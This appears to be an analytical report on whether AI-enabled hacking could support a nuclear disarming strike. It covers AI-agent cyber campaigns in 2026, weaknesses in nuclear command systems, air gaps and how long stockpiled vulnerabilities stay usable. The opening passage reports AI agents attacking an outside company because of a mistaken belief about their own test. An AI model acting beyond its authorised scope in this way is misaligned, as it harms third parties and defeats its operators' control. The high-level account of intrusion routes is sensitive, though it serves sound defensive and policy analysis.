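The case shows that hundreds of AI agents can organise a large attack without a human commander, which could be very useful in a disarming strike that has to hit many targets at once. But these agents attacked an outside company because of a mistaken belief about their own test, and a military commander would not want to risk that kind of behaviour during a nuclear crisis.

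People did more in the campaign against Taiwan. Dream, an Israeli security company, says it recovered the attackers' entire workspace of about 1,400 files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes 12 waves of attacks over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once. Between waves, the system searched security publications for techniques that suited its targets. It also discarded seven of its own findings as false, which looks like a clear improvement on GTG-1002's campaign, in which people had to check everything Claude reported.

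Calling the attack "fully autonomous" is an exaggeration. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that, according to Taiwan's digital ministry, the attackers combined manual work with AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, also pointed out that someone had to choose the targets and set the objective. Dream, which sells security to governments, declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't check its figures. But the ministry independently confirmed that the attack happened and that AI agents took part.

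Attackers no longer have to build such a system themselves. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese security engineer released Artex, a penetration-testing program. A user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Artex works with any AI model and that attackers mostly choose cheap Chinese ones from DeepSeek. Unlike GTG-1002, most of these attackers therefore don't depend on an American company that might be watching.

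The engineer removed Artex from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but other people already had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks.

### Familiar weaknesses and one new flaw

The agents that attacked Taiwan found test pages that logged in anyone who asked, and employee passwords that followed a predictable pattern based on staff numbers. They cracked 85 accounts this way. The government's single sign-on system, which lets staff use one login for many services, then gave 84 of them access to internal systems without further checks.

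The attackers' software had estimated a 99% chance that this step would work, and it worked 84 times out of 85 (98.8%). But all 84 successes relied on the same weakness in the sign-on system, so as evidence of the reliability a disarming strike would need, they are closer to one success than to 84. If the government had required a second check at that point, probably all of them would have failed.

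American agencies describe other attacks in similar terms. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that tools like Artex change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, attackers typically combine several small configuration mistakes to gain an administrator's powers. Some Artex attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

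AI companies' accidents fit the same pattern. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, says most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed logins.

The main exception is a case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), in which Google for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker was a criminal who planned to use the exploit against many organisations at once, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Google said that finding it early may have prevented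 the campaign.

This case has no known victim, and the claim that AI played a role rests on Google's judgement. It still matters because if a criminal could get a zero-day with AI's help, a state very likely could too. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that the publicly documented zero-days found by AI all belong to known classes of vulnerability, which may help defenders know what to look for.

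### Damage and detection

The attack on the Commission caused the longest disruption of the five. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that it affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than 10 days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the attackers may not have directly caused all of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

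The link to Artex is less certain than some accounts suggest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, had identified the tool as Artex.

Most of the other attackers wanted data or money. Artex users stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The security company Trend Micro found that an AI agent used in attacks in Mexico had helped with everything from breaking in to moving between machines.

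States have used these tools as well. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for an Artex attack on ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. The attackers then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. By going through one supplier, an attacker can try many targets with little effort, and might reach companies that serve the armed forces the same way. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers further operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

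Britain's NCSC says that attacks by current tools are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier. The FBI also says that Artex makes enough attempts to set off alarms, but that it works too fast for defenders to keep up easily. Taiwan's first warnings, for example, probably came after the agents had finished.

Late detection does little harm to a thief who already has the data, but it could still ruin preparations for a disarming strike. In the final minutes of a strike, however, speed might matter more than stealth.

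### Are AI-assisted attacks increasing?

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

This seems at odds with what British officials said a few weeks earlier, in early November, that they had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Martin had also written in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

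These statements can all be true. AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply from a small number without changing the total much. Investigations also take time, and Artex only appeared in the summer. But the best explanation may be that the attackers aren't using the newly discovered flaws. A guessable password or a forgotten test page works just as well and doesn't require an exploit. Record patching fixes neither, so the number of flaws that AI finds is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

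Other governments have reported similar attacks. CISA says it has responded to "numerous incidents" at US civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations, but would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Switzerland has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. Alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany describe familiar attacks that have become faster and more widespread (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

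David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. AI does well when success is easy to recognise, and an attacker can see whether an exploit works. A defender's mistake can break the system they are trying to protect. In a disarming strike, though, it would be much less clear to the attacker whether the attack had succeeded.

The rise in attacks is weak evidence about hardened targets, which should have fewer of these basic mistakes. But armed forces do make mistakes, and an AI agent that could reach their systems would search for those mistakes much more thoroughly than a person would.

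### Did any attack come close to a weapon?

The most worrying target on the list is probably Taiwan's nuclear safety agency. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the attackers "moved into" the agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter say only that the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities, and SecureWorld also describes scanning. It is more likely that the agents only scanned the agency. Either way, the agency is a civilian regulator, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons to disarm.

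The FBI lists defence among the industries that Artex users have targeted, but its alert doesn't describe an attack on a weapon or a command system. The US Department of Defense suffered a data breach in 2026, but Greig mentions it in a general list of recent cyber incidents, so it isn't evidence that an AI tool got into a Pentagon network.

In November 2026, some of the NSA's internal systems failed during the same week as several large outages elsewhere. The agency said its systems failed during routine maintenance, and Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking any of the outages to Artex. AI had no publicly known role in the cyber operations that accompanied American military action in Iran and Venezuela.

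### What secrecy does to the record

States would hide their best operations, so the public record probably leaves out the cases that matter most for a first strike. Victims also keep quiet. The European Commission confirmed the attack on it four weeks after the first signs, and only after journalists had reported it. Its spokesperson explained that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. The FBI's December warning about AI attacks on governments and infrastructure names no victims. When Dream's report came out, Trey Ford of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd called the attack "the first one we've heard about."

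The known cases are also a biased sample. Noisy tools get caught more often than quiet ones, and when criminals steal customers' data, the victims have to be told. Artex therefore does not show that all AI-run attacks are noisy and rely on simple mistakes.

But secrecy is not evidence that AI has reached nuclear command systems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has secretly used AI to break into these systems, and a 90% chance that such an operation would stay secret. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate slightly, to about 18%, because silence is more likely if there was no operation.

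Governments know more than the public does. The NCSC says in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* that its assessments use classified intelligence as well as open sources. But even intelligence agencies could miss an intruder who was only waiting. A state with hidden access to a rival's command network would have no reason to disable anything before a war, so there would be no outage to investigate.

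## How do military and nuclear command systems differ from the targets tested?

Nuclear command systems are much harder to reach than the targets in public AI tests, and people can do some of the work when the computers fail. But the software isn't necessarily harder to hack. American testers have repeatedly taken control of new weapons with simple methods, so isolation and backups may protect nuclear command systems more than code quality does.

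### What is known about nuclear command systems

The American nuclear command system is the best documented. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that it consists of more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites that watch for missile launches, radars, detectors of nuclear explosions, command posts, and the links between leaders and forces. Winter-Levy added that states use different software and radio frequencies in different parts of their systems, and that some parts may not be digital at all. By comparison, AISI's hardest test network, Zero Energy, used the same Microsoft product to manage accounts in all three of its sections.

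Many military computers are embedded, meaning they sit inside a radar, radio or missile and do one job. They may run custom code on unusual processors and have no user accounts, so the login theft that worked on Zero Energy wouldn't work on them. But according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), many weapons also contain commercial and open-source software, and any flaws in it.

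Some of the hardware is very old. Until 2019, one American system that carried orders to nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Old equipment has few connections, and an attacker may struggle to find a working copy. But its code may lack protections such as a randomized memory layout. Modernization is making these systems more like ordinary ones. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reported that the agency responsible for American warheads was putting more digital systems into the weapons and the factories that make them, and was still trying to list which ones might have vulnerabilities.

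Pimpale writes that many nuclear command networks are air-gapped, meaning they aren't connected to the internet. GAO warns that attackers might still get into such systems through USB sticks or discs. Attackers might also get in through radio and radar receivers, because these take in signals from outside.

Orders can also travel by several separate channels. Pimpale describes five:

| Channel | Main use | Main weaknesses |
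|---|---|---|
| Buried cables | Silos and fixed bases | Bombs, if the attacker knows the routes |
| Satellites | Warnings and orders, including to mobile launchers | Small number of satellites |
| High-frequency radio | Messages over hundreds of miles | Nuclear explosions disrupt it |
| Very-low-frequency radio | Submarines near the surface | Large fixed transmitters, and backup aircraft with weak signals |
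| Extremely-low-frequency radio | Russian and Chinese submarines at depth | Large fixed transmitters, and too slow to carry a launch order |

All of these weaknesses are physical. An attacker could bomb a transmitter or jam a signal without finding a software flaw, so AI that writes exploits wouldn't help with either. Hacking would matter more if several channels shared a component, such as the same encryption device, because one flaw could then affect all of them.

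Pimpale thinks an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines, since every channel that reaches them is vulnerable. Cutting off silos would be harder, because a state can cheaply bury many spare cables. But he found no evidence that any country has a deeply buried cable network used only for its nuclear forces.

Outsiders know very little about how reliable these links are. The United States tests them regularly, including by simulating Minuteman missile launches twice a year, but the performance data are classified. As a result, the overall probability that an order would get through is unknown, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined whether that control would survive a nuclear attack, but the Pentagon has not released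 even a redacted version. Public claims about how easily an attacker could hack these systems therefore rest on much less evidence than claims about Chrome or Linux.

### Where software matters between warning and launch

The six steps that Pimpale lists between a warning and a launch depend on software to different degrees:

| Step | What software does | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect an attack | Picks missiles out of satellite and radar data | A second type of sensor, or the explosions themselves |
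| The warning reaches leaders | Sends and displays the data | A call over another channel |
| Leaders choose a response | Shows the attack and the options | Human judgement |
| Orders and codes go out | Encrypts and sends messages | Other radio bands, cables or aircraft |
| Crews launch | Runs the launch equipment | Remote launch from an aircraft, for some American missiles |
| Missiles fly clear | Steers the missile | Nothing, but an attacker has no obvious way to reach it |

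Software matters most in the first two steps, because leaders can't see incoming missiles for themselves. False data has reached senior officials before. One night in 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by phone that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. A minute before he planned to call the president, he heard in a second call that it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether the cause was a faulty chip or a training tape loaded by mistake. In 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a missile launch warning from a Soviet satellite, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

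Both cases show that computers can mislead the people who rely on them by reporting an attack that doesn't exist, but also that people can catch the mistake in time. An attacker planning a disarming strike needs the opposite error, where the computers show nothing or are so unreliable that leaders wait. A clumsy attempt could set off a false alarm and provoke the launch that the attacker was trying to prevent.

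The attacker's gain also depends on the opponent's launch policy. Pimpale thinks the United States would probably wait for a confirmed nuclear explosion before launching its land-based missiles, based on a 1981 directive and a Clinton-era official's statement. Delaying a warning would harm such a country less, because it already expects to absorb the first explosions. Russia and China have moved towards launching on warning, so an attacker might gain more by blinding their sensors.

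The later steps depend more on people and on arrangements made in advance. Winter-Levy describes Russia's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the country's leaders were gone. Pimpale, however, writes that the system passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. He cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners considered full automation but rejected it as too dangerous.

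The difference matters because a hacker might disable an automatic trigger but could not remove an officer's authority to act. Pimpale guesses that such a transfer of authority takes 5 to 15 minutes. That delay could help an attacker whose missiles are already in flight, but it would not by itself disarm the other side.

### How weak are military systems?

GAO found that nearly all the major weapons the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could keep them from carrying out their missions. A two-person team got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults when installing commercial software.

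The operators were also bad at noticing intruders. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On a third system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had learned to ignore it. In one case, the developers had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier test had found.

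AI agents exploited these same kinds of mistakes in Taiwan and elsewhere. An agent that could get onto networks like these would probably do well, which is the best reason not to assume that military networks are hardened.

But GAO examined weapons still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the flaws before anyone used them in combat. GAO also kept the weapons' names secret, so readers can't tell whether any were nuclear. One system kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and people who could physically reach it. However, GAO thought the tests had probably missed many flaws, because the testers had limited time and mostly used basic or moderately advanced methods.

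More recent results come from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face. Six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 30% of systems had passed. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the sample is small, the systems differ each year, and the judgement also covers threats such as missiles and jamming. In some tests, parts of the system were off-limits to the hackers.

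DOT&E's other findings suggest ways to reach a system that has no internet connection. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that fairly simple cyberattacks by radio had disrupted critical missions. In 2025 its teams tried to get into secure buildings in nine exercises, and at several sites they found weaknesses that gave them access to computers. One of the nine exercises was for Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, but DOT&E doesn't say which sites had these weaknesses.

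DOT&E also tests parts of the nuclear command system directly. The detailed results are secret, but DOT&E reported that defenders had improved at combining data from several nuclear networks during a 2025 exercise.

The Pentagon plans for intruders who are already inside its networks. In the 2022 fiscal year, its testing office, DOT&E, wrote that years of tests supported the assumption that adversaries had already broken in. The Pentagon is responding with "zero trust", a design that keeps checking users and devices after they are inside. It aims to have zero trust in its weapons by 2035, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

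The Pentagon's testing has limits. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* warned in 2019 of a widening gap between the Pentagon's test hackers and those of hostile states. According to Legis1, GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing across 173 weapons programmes.

All of this evidence is about American systems. An American first strike would have to defeat Russian or Chinese ones, and neither country publishes comparable audits. Russian and Chinese engineers probably make similar mistakes, since default passwords and slow repairs aren't peculiar to the United States. But an American attacker couldn't assume that a particular system had a particular flaw without first checking.

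### Can defenders make the software much stronger?

Engineers can make some military software extremely difficult to hack. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which relied on formal verification. This method uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs can rule out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows.

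The programme's best-known test used an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. Engineers rebuilt one of its main computers around seL4, a small operating-system kernel that comes with such a proof. The kernel keeps programs in separate compartments and lets them communicate only through approved channels, so the engineers could keep some older, unverified code without letting it interfere with the flight controls. DARPA's hackers had six weeks and far more access than a real attacker could expect. They started with control of the compartment that ran the camera but couldn't break out of it or disrupt the flight.

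Formal verification is a problem for arguments that assume a good enough AI can hack anything. If a proof rules out buffer overflows in a program, even a superintelligence can't exploit one there. It would have to attack something the proof left out, and proofs usually leave out a lot. A proof covers only the properties that the engineers wrote down, and it assumes that the hardware works as described. It doesn't stop an operator from giving away a password or an enemy from jamming a radio.

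Verification also takes a lot of labor. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, but its proof took roughly 20 person-years, and a modern fighter plane runs millions of lines. AI may reduce this labor considerably, because it can try many proofs and software can automatically reject the wrong ones, much as hacking agents use automatic checks to find working exploits. Outsiders don't know how much nuclear command software has been verified.

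### What past operations required

Stuxnet is still the best public example of malware that crossed an air gap and damaged equipment. It spread on USB sticks and by exploiting four Windows zero-days. Its first victims included Iranian companies that probably carried it into the Natanz plant unknowingly. It did damage only if it found Siemens controllers connected to specific equipment in a specific arrangement. One version changed the centrifuges' speed while hiding the changes from the operators.

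Stuxnet's developers needed to know the equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in detail, and they reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same design. By outside estimates, Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran kept enriching uranium. A loss of that size can be a success for sabotage, but a disarming strike would have to disable a much larger share of its targets.

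The attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 was faster and broader. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of the company's modems across Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Viasat reported that the hackers got in through a badly configured virtual private network and reached the system that managed the modems. They then sent ordinary management commands that overwrote key data in each modem's memory.

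The Viasat hack came closest of these cases to the simultaneous effect that a disarming strike needs, because one management system controlled all the modems and the hackers didn't have to break into each one. It began with an ordinary mistake of the kind AI agents now find. But the network was commercial, and the Ukrainian army mainly used it as a backup for land lines, according to a Ukrainian official who had first called the attack a huge loss of communications. The army kept fighting, and Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems.

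The role of hacking in the January 2026 American raid on Caracas is harder to judge. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that General Caine spoke of Cyber Command and Space Command "layering different effects" to clear a path for the raid, and that President Trump credited "a certain expertise" for the blackout. Cyberattacks also interfered with air-defence radar, according to a New York Times report cited by SecurityWeek. But experts told CyberScoop that the physical damage alone could explain the power cuts. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* estimated battle damage at four sites.

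The raid appears to have taken a lot of preparation. American intelligence had closely studied the Venezuelan president's daily routine, and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, thinks finding the cyber targets probably took months. Nobody has publicly shown that AI played a part in the hacking. Stuxnet and the Viasat attack predate AI agents that can break into networks, so these cases show what skilled people needed. AI might now shorten some of that work.

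### What an attacker would still need

No public AI test has required a model to discover how a secret military system is set up, obtain a copy of it and find a way in. Even Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, gave the model a connection to the network.

AI could probably help most with the first task. A state's spies may collect far more contracts, manuals, emails and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI could search this material for clues about which radio, processor or software version an opponent uses. Break-ins at contractors could supply more. But AI can't find details that the material doesn't contain, and records go out of date when a technician replaces a part or changes a setting.

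An attacker might avoid some of this work by sending in an AI agent that studies the system after it arrives and adapts to it, whereas Stuxnet's developers had to decide almost everything beforehand. In AISI's tests, though, the models sent commands over a live connection. An air-gapped network doesn't have one, so an agent inside it would have to run on the computers it found there. Powerful models need a lot of memory and processing, so a decades-old command computer couldn't run one, and a newer machine might slow down enough for someone to notice.

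AI could also do much of the work of building a copy. It could reconstruct source code from a compiled program, write software that imitates a missing device, and compare the copy's behaviour with recorded signals from the original.

Pentagon planners already have a tool called COLE that models a network, imports lists of its software components and generates possible routes of attack, according to DOT&E. A tool like this still needs accurate data about the target. A copy of the target's machines also leaves out the crew, who might pick up a telephone or switch to a backup that the attacker didn't know about.

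Even the United States has trouble testing its own cyber weapons. In fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) didn't have enough data to judge whether Cyber Command's combined cyber warfare tools worked well, and it called for more test infrastructure.

AI probably helps an attacker least with getting in, especially when the system has no outside connection. It could write convincing messages to employees, look for a supplier whose updates reach the isolated network, or design a radio signal that triggers a flaw in a receiver. Each of these could work without anyone entering the building. But if the only route is a maintenance laptop that never leaves the base, a person has to bribe or trick the technician who uses it, or get into the building themselves.

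## Could an attacker keep its AI-found flaws secret and unpatched until a strike?

An attacker could probably keep some flaws unpatched for years, especially in military equipment that rarely gets updates, but it couldn't safely count on any particular set of them staying that way. AI makes it harder to keep flaws open in widely used software, where defenders now find thousands of them, although they fix them much more slowly.

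### How a stock of flaws decays

A flaw stops being useful to an attacker once the software's maker patches it and the target installs the patch. It can also disappear by accident when a programmer rewrites the code or a technician replaces the machine. Somebody else may also find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, and report it or quietly fix it.

The attacker may not notice when a flaw it was saving has been fixed. Anyone can download the newest version of Chrome and check whether an old exploit still works, but an attacker can't do this with software that runs only on an isolated military network. Testing the exploit on the real network could expose it. A defender who finds a flaw might even leave it in place and watch for intruders.

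*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), has the best figures from before modern AI on how long flaws stay secret. It uses records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of which were still publicly unknown. On average, a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after its initial discovery. A quarter became public in less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter took more than 9.5. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

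If flaws die at a constant rate and last *L* years on average, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*). An attacker who started with 100 flaws and added none would have roughly this many left:

| Average life | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (RAND's estimate) | 87 | 65 | 48 |
| 2 years | 61 | 22 | 8 |
| 1 year | 37 | 5 | 1 |

The two shorter lifespans are only illustrations, since nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. But even at RAND's pre-AI rate, an attacker would lose about half its stock of flaws in five years.

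The 5.7% figure probably understates rediscovery for military purposes, because it counts only flaws that became public. Ablon and Bogart could not see which flaws other private groups or foreign intelligence agencies had also found. They found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was public, that reliably predicted a long life, though their sample may have been too small to reveal one. An attacker therefore can't just choose the flaws that will last. Ablon and Bogart advise planners to rely on a specific zero-day mostly for short-term operations.

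A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, estimated the cost of replacing lost flaws. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues simulated a programme that develops 20 cyber weapons or components a year. They estimated in 2023 that keeping at least five working at all times would cost about $125–375 million over five years. In their worst case, where each flaw lasts only until the next minor software update, the cost rises to about $625 million.

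Tierney and colleagues' data on 233 flaws suggest much shorter lifespans than the 2017 study does. The median lifespan was 63 days for desktop software, 167 days for industrial control systems and 510 days for business network infrastructure, though the last two medians are based on only eight and ten flaws. All the flaws had been caught and patched, so the data leave out those that stayed secret. Tierney and colleagues also had to assume that each flaw dated from the last major update, though some were probably older.

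An attacker can avoid some of this decay by using a flaw early to break in and install an implant, a program that preserves the attacker's access even if the flaw is later patched. But Tierney and colleagues assumed that an implant takes at least four times the resources of an exploit, and the attacker also has to keep it hidden until the strike.

### What mass discovery does to the stock

AI can help an attacker find flaws faster, but it can also shorten the time each one lasts. In the long run, the size of the attacker's stock equals the number of new flaws found each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. If AI lets an attacker find flaws ten times as fast but cuts their average life to a tenth, the stock stays the same size. The attacker would have to replace it ten times as often, which was impractical when each exploit took skilled people weeks but may be feasible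 now that models such as Mythos can write some in hours.

The total number of flaws can also be misleading, because a disarming strike requires flaws in particular systems. A thousand flaws in web browsers would not make up for the loss of one in a missile-warning computer.

There is strong evidence that flaws in popular software are now found and fixed sooner. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can repair important software before attackers have similar tools. The May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. An attacker with a stock of Firefox flaws would very likely have lost some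 of them in that release.

Martin reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the year's jump in recorded flaws at 21 large organisations. Its count includes only disclosed flaws, so it can't measure how many an attacker is keeping secret.

AI may also make rediscovery more likely, because attackers and defenders often use similar models on the same code. The security company VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. The firm AISLE had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases show that two AI searches can find the same flaw, but not how often that happens.

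How much defenders' own searches hurt an attacker depends on how many flaws there are. If a program contains only a few usable flaws, two good searches will probably find the same ones, but if it contains thousands, defenders can fix hundreds and leave most of the attacker's stock untouched. Ablon and Bogart could not tell which of these explained the low overlap in their data. The huge numbers found in 2026 suggest that flaws are plentiful in large programs, which is bad for defenders in the short run. A small, carefully written program in a weapon could have far fewer.

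### Why so many flaws stay open

Finding a flaw doesn't close it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That figure says little about how long they would stay open, since Anthropic had only recently found them. Its later counts are more useful. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for open-source software in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

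| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled between the two dates, even though the patched share doubled. In that time, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every additional one it knew to be patched.

The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic says it misses some patches that developers release without a public notice. But it also concedes that its reports add to the load on already overloaded developers. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteer developers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of patches odd and objects that Anthropic won't release enough detail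 for outsiders to understand why it is so low.

Companies can fix their own code faster. Users of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Defence ministries that own their source code may be able to do something similar, if they can install the fixes on their equipment.

Installing the patch is often the slowest step. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about having to stop the equipment. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in old software that no longer gets patches "immortal".

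Military equipment is probably slow to get updates too, often for better reasons. A crew can't easily take a warning radar offline, and someone has to carry updates by hand to a network with no outside connection. GAO's weapons audit found known flaws that developers had left unfixed. Slow updates also help the attacker's exploits keep working, because the settings and software versions they depend on change less often.

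A patch can help an attacker who never found the flaw. The attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what the developer fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. IAPS cites a public tracker that put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. A military system that contains an open-source component and waits six months for updates could therefore become *more* exposed when defenders elsewhere find and patch many flaws. This risk doesn't apply to custom code, whose patches the public never sees.

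### How long might one state stay ahead?

Slow repairs matter most while only one side has the best AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best public measure of how quickly others catch up. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on individual hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released about seven months earlier.

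After a rival gets an equally good model, it still has to search its software, write patches and install them. Tierney and colleagues found that minor updates for industrial control systems came out every 178 days on average. If a rival's military updated its equipment at that pace, an attacker with a four-to-seven-month lead in AI would have about 10 to 13 months before the next update closed the flaws. If the rival could patch within two weeks, the attacker would have about 4.5 to 7.5 months. Both estimates assume that the rival finds the same flaws almost immediately after getting the model, so the real window could be considerably longer.

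In August 2026, over 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that civilian defenders had a similar window. They said organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

AISI's figures may not describe a secret state programme. The measured gap starts when a company releases a model, but the company may have used it privately long before. A state with access to unreleased models could therefore be further ahead than the gap suggests. It could also train a model specifically to attack a rival's equipment and spend far more on computing than a normal test allows. IAPS thinks such a state might stop relying on a fixed stock of flaws and instead search the target's software for new ones whenever it needs them. That would greatly reduce the problem of decay, provided the attacker had an up-to-date copy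 of the software.

The gap could also be smaller than it looks, because a rival state may have private models that are better than the open-weight ones, or may steal the leader's. AISI tested only two open models and made no special effort to maximize their performance. It cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. IAPS expected Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level by November 2026 or sooner, based on an estimated seven-month lag in general AI ability.

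### The cryptographic weaknesses that two companies are withholding

Researchers have already used AI to help make potentially dangerous discoveries whose details they are keeping secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

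Anthropic doesn't always keep such results secret. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings were probably kept secret because they concern cryptography that people rely on now. However, the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

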